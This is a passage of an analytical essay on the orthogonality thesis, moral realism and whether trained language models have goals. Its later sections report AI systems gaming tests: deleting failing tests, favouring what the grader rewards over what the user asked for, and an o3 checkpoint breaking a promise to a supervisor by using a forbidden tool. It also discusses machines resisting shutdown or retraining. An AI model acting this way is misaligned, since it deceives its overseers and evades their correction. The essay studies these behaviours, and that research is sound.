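Müller and Cannon list four explanations of how a superintelligent machine might keep a bad goal: it cannot reflect on its goals, it can but never does, it reflects but never revises them, or it revises them but does not act on the revision. Häggström rejects the first because a superintelligent machine can by definition do what people can, and the last because a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He is unsure how often a machine would reflect on its final goal, but he expects that it would rarely change that goal.

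Suppose a machine built to make paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would lead to. If keeping its goal would lead to a million paperclips and switching would lead to a thousand, it keeps its goal, and its reasoning contains no mistake. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that such a machine can reconsider its goal but may have no motive to change it.

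Other agents could give a machine a reason to change its goal. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that threatens to destroy a paperclip maker unless it adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. Switching would lead to more paperclips, so the paperclip maker switches. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that how much a machine changes its goals depends on its rivals. A machine far stronger than everything around it can keep its original goal. One that must deal with a few powerful agents will probably make some changes, for instance so that those agents can trust its promises. Many equally powerful machines competing to survive might give up almost all of their original goals and end up with nearly the same ones.

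Miller and colleagues therefore reject a strong version of orthogonality, in which almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. They accept a weak version, in which each such pair is possible in some environment. Their examples give Müller and Cannon little support, because the machines change their goals under pressure rather than from an understanding of what is good. The goals the machines end up sharing could be as bad for people as the goal of making paperclips.

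The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip-making machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that such a machine's goal would have been to make paperclips only until something worthier came along. His answer makes it true by definition that a machine never changes its final goal on moral grounds, since any machine that appeared to do so would count as having had a different goal all along. Häggström admits that there is "a bit of circularity" in this. The definition doesn't establish whether a real machine would have a fixed final goal.

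People often don't seem to have a fixed final goal. Häggström suggests that we try out different aims because we are confused about what we want, and that a machine's rigid devotion to paperclips could be a sign of clarity. Müller and Cannon see this human flexibility as an exercise of intelligence. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise by thinking about them. But hunger strikers refuse food for a cause, so such drives are unlikely to be all that people ultimately care about.

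### If there are moral facts

Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. Häggström concedes that his case for stable goals would mostly collapse if three claims were all true: moral realism is correct, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral facts, and any such agent who knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Philosophers call a version of the third claim internalism.

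Dung reports a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The true figure is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists hold only that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

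Dung argues that even strict internalism wouldn't protect us. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and feel no pull to behave well. Strict internalists generally accept that such a person could exist, but they say the professor doesn't sincerely judge anything to be wrong, because a sincere judgement would come with some motivation. By the same reasoning, a machine could say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and internalists would conclude only that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

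This reply works against internalism as a view about what counts as a moral judgement. It doesn't refute the bolder view, which Müller and Cannon trace to Kant, that greater rationality itself brings moral insight and the motivation to act on it. That view is a claim about how minds work, so a very capable machine with no moral motivation would be a counterexample.

Some recent moral realists are more hopeful. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes "natural alignment", in which an AI that is a moral agent discovers objective values and adopts them, whatever its designers wanted. The paper also observes that moral laws, unlike physical ones, can be broken. An AI could therefore know the same moral truths as we do and still act against them, as people do.

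A perfectly moral machine would not necessarily be safe for people either. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that only pleasure has value. A moral machine might then convert all matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggests, as a compromise, that the machine leave us the Milky Way.

Moral realism is one of four challenges that Häggström raised against what he calls the Omohundro–Bostrom framework, the combination of orthogonality and instrumental convergence. The others concern goals that refer to themselves, the messiness of human motivation and a problem from physics. The physicist Max Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, asked what goals could mean in a world where everything is an arrangement of elementary particles. Suppose a machine's goal is to protect living things, and as its science advances, it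 finds no sharp line between living and non-living matter. It has to decide what its goal covers, and the original wording may not settle this. Greater understanding would have changed what the machine pursues without any moral discovery. Häggström judged the four challenges "far from conclusive", but thought they called for caution about predictions based on the framework.

### What is possible and what is likely

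Writers use "orthogonality" for claims of very different strength. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* defines it as the claim that at least one possible agent exists for each combination of intelligence level and goal, not that every way of building agents would allow every goal. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, criticises people for defending this modest claim and then writing as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely.

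| Claim | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with means doesn't include judging ends | A definition | Nothing, though one may prefer another definition |
| A highly capable agent could have almost any goal | A claim about what is possible | A proof that some goals make good planning impossible |
| People could build such an agent if they tried | A claim about engineering | Repeated failure by skilled builders |
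| The systems people do build will probably have bad goals | A prediction | Evidence that ordinary training reliably produces good goals |

Parfit's man supports only the first claim, while Armstrong's arguments support the second and, less firmly, the third. The warning about AI requires more than possibility but less than the fourth claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states a suitable middle position, that making a system very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare.

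Several critics dispute the prediction. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence can't realistically be completely separated from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may be right about organisms, but even if intelligence always comes with values, they may be as different from ours as a wasp's are. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that these values may not be human ones. It argues that competition favours goals that lead agents to become more intelligent and keep their options open. Those goals are different from both human morality and making paperclips.

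The philosopher Peter Railton, whose proposal Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to morally important features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. He points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, systems that become very capable would also tend to become morally sensitive, and removing that sensitivity would damage their other abilities. Dung replies that moral understanding needn't bring moral motivation, but he acknowledges that Railton is describing what happens by default, not what must happen. Such a default would make the danger much smaller, even though orthogonality would still be true.

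Language models provide some evidence, though people often read too much into it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a model that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence against the old picture of a highly intelligent machine that takes its instructions far too literally. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) treats models' good answers to ethical questions as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. But the thesis is about what a machine pursues, so it allows a machine to understand ethics perfectly. Developers also train models to give decent answers, so the answers can't show that decency comes from intelligence alone.

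People seem inclined to infer morality from intelligence anyway. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026) reports a consistent tendency to credit intelligent machines with both moral competence and the motivation to be moral.

Dung proposes a better test, which is whether a system needs particular goals to acquire particular abilities. Reinforcement learning suggests that it often doesn't. The same methods can train a system to maximise almost any reward, and some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles forever because that scored points. Nobody knows whether training on an equally arbitrary reward could produce the full range of a superintelligent machine's abilities. Dung's argument also assumes that a system's reward determines its final goal, at least in a loose sense of "goal" that describes patterns in behaviour.

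## Do trained models have objectives in the sense required?

Dung's argument assumes that training a system on a reward gives it a goal. Russell's definition also takes a machine's objective as given, but nobody writes one down for a language model. Developers train it on different quantities in turn, users tell it in words what they want, and the same model may repair a database for one person and write a sonnet for another.

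### The trainer's objective, the user's and the model's

*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) divides the training of a modern language model into three stages. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a vast collection of web text. It then imitates better examples, many with the reasoning written out. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. The grader is often a program, such as a set of tests that the model's code must pass. Lambert says this stage covers about a million practice environments and now generally takes more computing than the first.

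What the grader rewards, what the user asks for and what the model pursues can all differ. Suppose a developer gives a coding model a point whenever all the tests pass. One practice task asks it to make an invoice program charge the right tax, but a faulty test expects the wrong tax, so only a program that charges the wrong tax would earn the point. The model deletes the faulty test instead of following the instruction or satisfying the test. This trick has often earned it the point before, but this time the developer grades with a separate copy of the tests, so it earns nothing.

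As with *E. coli*, whether the model has succeeded depends on which objective one chooses. It has failed if judged by the instruction or the reward, but succeeded completely if its objective is to get rid of failing tests.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recounts a well-known experiment that produced a simpler mismatch. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead. The coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level, so nobody could tell the two behaviours apart until the researchers moved the coin.

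### What reward does to a model

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that developers shouldn't expect a model to want its reward. His essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, concerns policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning methods that developers mostly use on language models. In the simplest of them,

change to the network = learning rate × reward × the direction that makes the chosen action likelier

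The reward is a multiplier in the developer's training calculation, and the network may never perceive it. Suppose a robot earns a point for each piece of rubbish it bins. Training strengthens whatever computation led it to the rubbish, perhaps a link between seeing rubbish in the middle of its view and closing its gripper. The robot may learn to bin rubbish very well without any notion of points.

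Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses getting reward over completing the task when it can't do both. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would skip the pizza and take the reward.

His argument shows that training a model on reward doesn't automatically make reward its objective. But a network can learn to plan, and its plans may come to include its own score, so the training method alone doesn't rule out a reward optimizer. Cheating doesn't prove that a model is one, because a model that writes the expected answers straight into its program may just be repeating a solution that training strengthened.

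A similar puzzle arises for people. De Font Reaulx points out that whatever plays the role of reward in us should be simple enough to match innate signals but should also be what we are fundamentally trying to achieve. The taste of sugar, for example, meets the first requirement much better than the second.

Russell is also concerned that models might acquire human goals through imitation. People write with goals in mind, so having similar goals could help a model predict their writing. In a 2023 lecture he said that some goals are safe to copy because everyone is happy whoever achieves them, but others are not, because they refer to the person who has them. If Russell likes coffee, it helps him if a robot learns to make him some, but not if it learns to want coffee for itself. People have many goals of this kind, and Russell's most alarming example is wanting to rule the universe.

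A model can imitate people without sharing their goals, as an actor does, and one trained on text by millions of authors has to be able to continue the writing of both honest and dishonest people. Imitation seems more likely to give it many goals that different contexts bring out than a single human-like one. This is only partly reassuring, because later training can make some of those goals more common.

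### Finding a goal in behaviour

Even if nobody can look up a model's objective, an observer might be able to infer it. Dennett, whose view of the thermostat Sutton adopted, called this method the intentional stance. The observer assumes that a thing has beliefs and desires, works out what it ought to do given them, and predicts that it will do that. Dennett thought anything whose behaviour this method reliably predicts has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

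Matt MacDermott and colleagues quantified the idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They measured how much better an observer can predict something's behaviour by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random. Because clumsy agents can have goals too, the observer makes one prediction for every level of success at the goal. Each prediction is otherwise as random as possible, to avoid adding further assumptions. The prediction that fits the behaviour best determines the score.

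For example, a thermostat might decide every hour whether to run the heater in a room that is too cold half the time and too warm the other half. Its supposed goal is to heat the room when it is cold and not when it is warm. Each prediction is then specified by one number, the probability p that the thermostat takes the right action in any given hour. A random guess has a 50% chance of matching the thermostat's action, and the score is the prediction's average improvement on that guess, in bits.

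| Device | How often it does the right thing | Best-fitting p | Score per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | 100% | 1 | 1 bit |
| Thermostat with an unreliable sensor | 90% | 0.9 | 0.53 bits |
| Heater jammed on | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |

The jammed heater rightly scores zero for this goal. But if the supposed goal is to make the room as hot as possible, the jammed heater takes the best action every hour and scores a full bit. Observation alone can't distinguish a device that has the goal of heating the room from one that is stuck.

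*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, proposes an experiment that can distinguish a device with heat as its objective from one whose switch is jammed on. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose an engineer reconnects the switch from a heater to a cooler. The first device would turn the switch off if it could learn of the change, while the jammed device would leave it on.

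The working thermostat fails this test too. If it is connected to a cooler instead of a heater, it still switches on when the room is cold and makes the room colder. Its designers would have wired it the other way round if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most trained systems the same way, because training would have produced a different policy in a different world, but the finished policy generally won't adapt once training stops.

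Current language models are less rigid than that. If a coding agent finds out that the command for saving a file now deletes it, it can stop using the command without any retraining. It would then pass the test for having the goal of saving the file, but the user gave it that goal a minute earlier. Testing whether it has any goal that lasts from one user to the next would take experiments across many different instructions.

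### How hard models try

An experimenter can also assign a goal and measure how much of its ability a model devotes to it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did this with eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

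It is hard to estimate how well a model would do if it used its full ability. The models worked in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but the readings had a typical error of 10%, so a careful builder would take several. In a separate task, the model only had to report the height of a single block, which showed how accurately it measured when it had nothing else to do. The researchers then simulated 10,000 towers built with that accuracy.

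Suppose towers built from random pairs of blocks average 15 centimetres. A model's towers would average 17.4 if it measured the blocks as well as it can, but they actually average 16.8. Its goal-directedness is (16.8 − 15) / (17.4 − 15) = 0.75. A weaker model that could reach only 16.8 with its best measuring would score 1 for the same towers, because it used its full measuring ability.

Most of the models fell short of the full score of 1, especially on tasks where they had to gather information. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Prompts urging the models to try harder helped only somewhat. Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, including one in which a fifth of the model's actions went wrong at random and stray Wikipedia passages interrupted the work.

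Developers have long since replaced these models, and Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length, which kept inventing the environment's replies. The distinction they drew is still useful. A student who could get an A but does the minimum achieves less than a weaker student who works hard. If we applied Russell's wording with the teacher's objective instead of the student's own, we would have to rank the lazy student as less intelligent.

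A low score also doesn't show why a model did less than it could. It may have lost track of the task or pursued another aim, such as keeping its answer short. A perfect score doesn't prove that a model has adopted the goal, either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns, as Bostrom does, that good behaviour may be only a means to a different goal.

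### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that aims for the grader's approval behaves identically to one that aims for what its developers intend. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished the two aims by changing what models believed the grader would reward.

Stating a grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well. When the researchers tried it, GPT-5.5 took the contrast between grader and user for a test and submitted code in the style the user preferred. They therefore used training to instil beliefs about what graders and users prefer. They made two copies of a model and trained each on roughly 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents might describe graders who reward single quotation marks in code and users who prefer double ones, while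 the other copy's documents reverse this. If the first copy then favours single marks and the second favours double, the model is following the grader.

Both halves of the contrast are necessary because, in early trials, a model given text about only one party's preference tended to treat the other parties as sharing it.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

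They then examined four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, its choices changed comparatively little.

The effect extended to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the job without it. Some documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, and others described the reverse. This is how often each checkpoint broke its promise:

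| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In one attempt, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leaders treated any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the tests would fail if it kept its word, then made the promise and used the tool anyway. In another task, with no implanted beliefs, a user asked for an odd number, but the prompt happened to reveal that a grader rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint gave an even number. Højmark and colleagues chose these examples because they were striking, so they don't show how common such reasoning is.

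Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two further models in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted its coding style towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned the models' particular tricks, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than a few ways to cheat.

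These results complicate Turner's argument but don't overturn it. He was right that reward doesn't automatically become a goal, since the early checkpoint's honesty depended only slightly on its estimate of what the grader would reward. But more of the same training made its honesty depend on that estimate much more. The even-number case also resembles Turner's test, because the model abandoned its assigned task for the sake of a score.

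The evidence for the trend comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The released o3 also had safety training that these checkpoints lacked. The method compares only the parties the researchers included, so a model might care more about something they left out. It also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being retrained. The two would behave alike under supervision, but the second would have no reason to please a grader that no longer had power over it.

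### Which motives training favours

Why would reinforcement learning produce reward-seeking at all? *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a recent language model, borrows an answer from population genetics. A behaviour spreads according to how common it already is and how much better it scores than the alternatives. In slightly simplified notation, the strength it gains from each batch of attempts is

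c × f × A

where f is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour, A is its average advantage over other attempts at the same task, and c is a constant of the training method. A behaviour that appears in 10% of attempts with an advantage of 0.5 gains 0.05c. One that appears in only 1% gains 0.02c even if its advantage is 2. The rarer behaviour scores far better, yet it spreads more slowly at first.

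The Beam developers found that this combination was a better predictor of how behaviours would change than their starting frequency alone. So imitation largely determines which behaviours are common at the start, and reward then selects among them. If Russell is right that models pick up human goals from text, reinforcement learning could spread whichever of those goals happen to score well.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework of this kind, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes mathematically the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

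Some rough arithmetic shows why. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates. A habit suited to one environment gains 3 units of strength from each update there, while reward-seeking gains 1 unit from every update in any environment. With two environments, each habit gets 500 updates and gains 1,500 units, more than the 1,000 that reward-seeking gains. With ten, each habit gets 100 updates and gains only 300 units, while reward-seeking still gains 1,000.

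*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. The required variety grows roughly as a power of how improbable reward-seeking was at the start.

Lambert's figure of a million environments suggests that training is already very varied, though many of those environments probably resemble each other. If thousands of them use the same kind of coding test, a trick for passing such tests is almost as general as reward-seeking, and the prediction would less clearly favour reward-seeking over the trick.

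Seeking reward is also only one of a larger family of motives that training would favour about equally, according to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from Redwood Research, describes the misbehaviour of current models as "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly like an effort to do well in training and evaluations. If that is right, models are moving towards having objectives in Russell's sense, though not ones their developers chose.

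### "Explicit or implicit" objectives in law

Legislators have had to define AI while this question remains unsettled. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". In November 2023 it replaced that phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives", and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the same words.

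The OECD's explanation of the change, which Russell helped to write, distinguishes explicit objectives from implicit ones. An objective is explicit if a developer programs it in directly. It may be implicit in a set of rules, as when a self-driving car follows traffic laws without representing their purpose, which is to protect lives. It may also be implicit in training. The explanation's example is ChatGPT, which acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

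The wider wording makes it hard for a company to argue that nobody gave its chatbot an objective and that the chatbot therefore isn't an AI system. The preamble to the AI Act also says that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. For example, a bank might use a chatbot to reduce calls to its branches, while the chatbot's objective is to answer questions.

A definition this loose is enough for a regulator, who only has to decide whether the law applies, but someone measuring intelligence needs to know which objective the system has, and calling the objective "implicit" doesn't identify it.

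### Judging a model that has no single objective

The simplest way to keep Russell's definition is to judge a model against an objective supplied from outside, so that it doesn't need one of its own. Legg and Hutter did this by making the goal part of the environment. Russell does something close to this in *Responsible AI*, where he describes general-purpose AI as able to quickly learn "high-quality behavior in 'any' task environment". In his textbook, a task environment includes the standard for judging success. On this reading, a model is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve whatever objectives people set it, even if it has no lasting goal.

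Almost every test of language models already works this way. The word "can" is important, though, because a model may not try. To measure ability, a tester must get the model's full effort, or estimate what full effort would have achieved, as Everitt and colleagues did. The tester must also state the objective completely. In the task with the promise, the late o3 checkpoint did very well if the objective was to finish the job, but badly if it was to finish honestly.

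An objective supplied from outside is of little help in predicting what a model will do when its instructions run out or conflict. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because tomorrow its goal will still be to win at chess. A language model that takes up a new goal with each user might resist being switched off halfway through a task, but have no goal that depends on what happens afterwards. Predictions like Omohundro's therefore depend on the model's own objectives and how long they last. Assistance games don't avoid this difficulty. Their designers have to give the machine the aim of serving a person, but developers of language models can only reward behaviour that seems to come from that aim.

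Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models without assuming a single objective. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside a model that influences its actions and may be active only in certain contexts. The coding model in the invoice example might have one pattern that leads it to delete failing tests and another that leads it to explain its work politely. This seems to describe such a model more naturally than a utility function that covers both behaviors. But cognitive patterns can't replace Russell's definition as a measure of intelligence, because they include no standard of success.

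The original wording therefore fits trained models to different degrees. It fits a model well if one goal predicts what the model does across many settings, including new ones, and badly if every setting requires a different goal. On the coding tasks that Højmark and colleagues used, the description "does what the grader rewards" fitted the late o3 checkpoint better than the early one, although OpenAI had never meant to give the model that goal.
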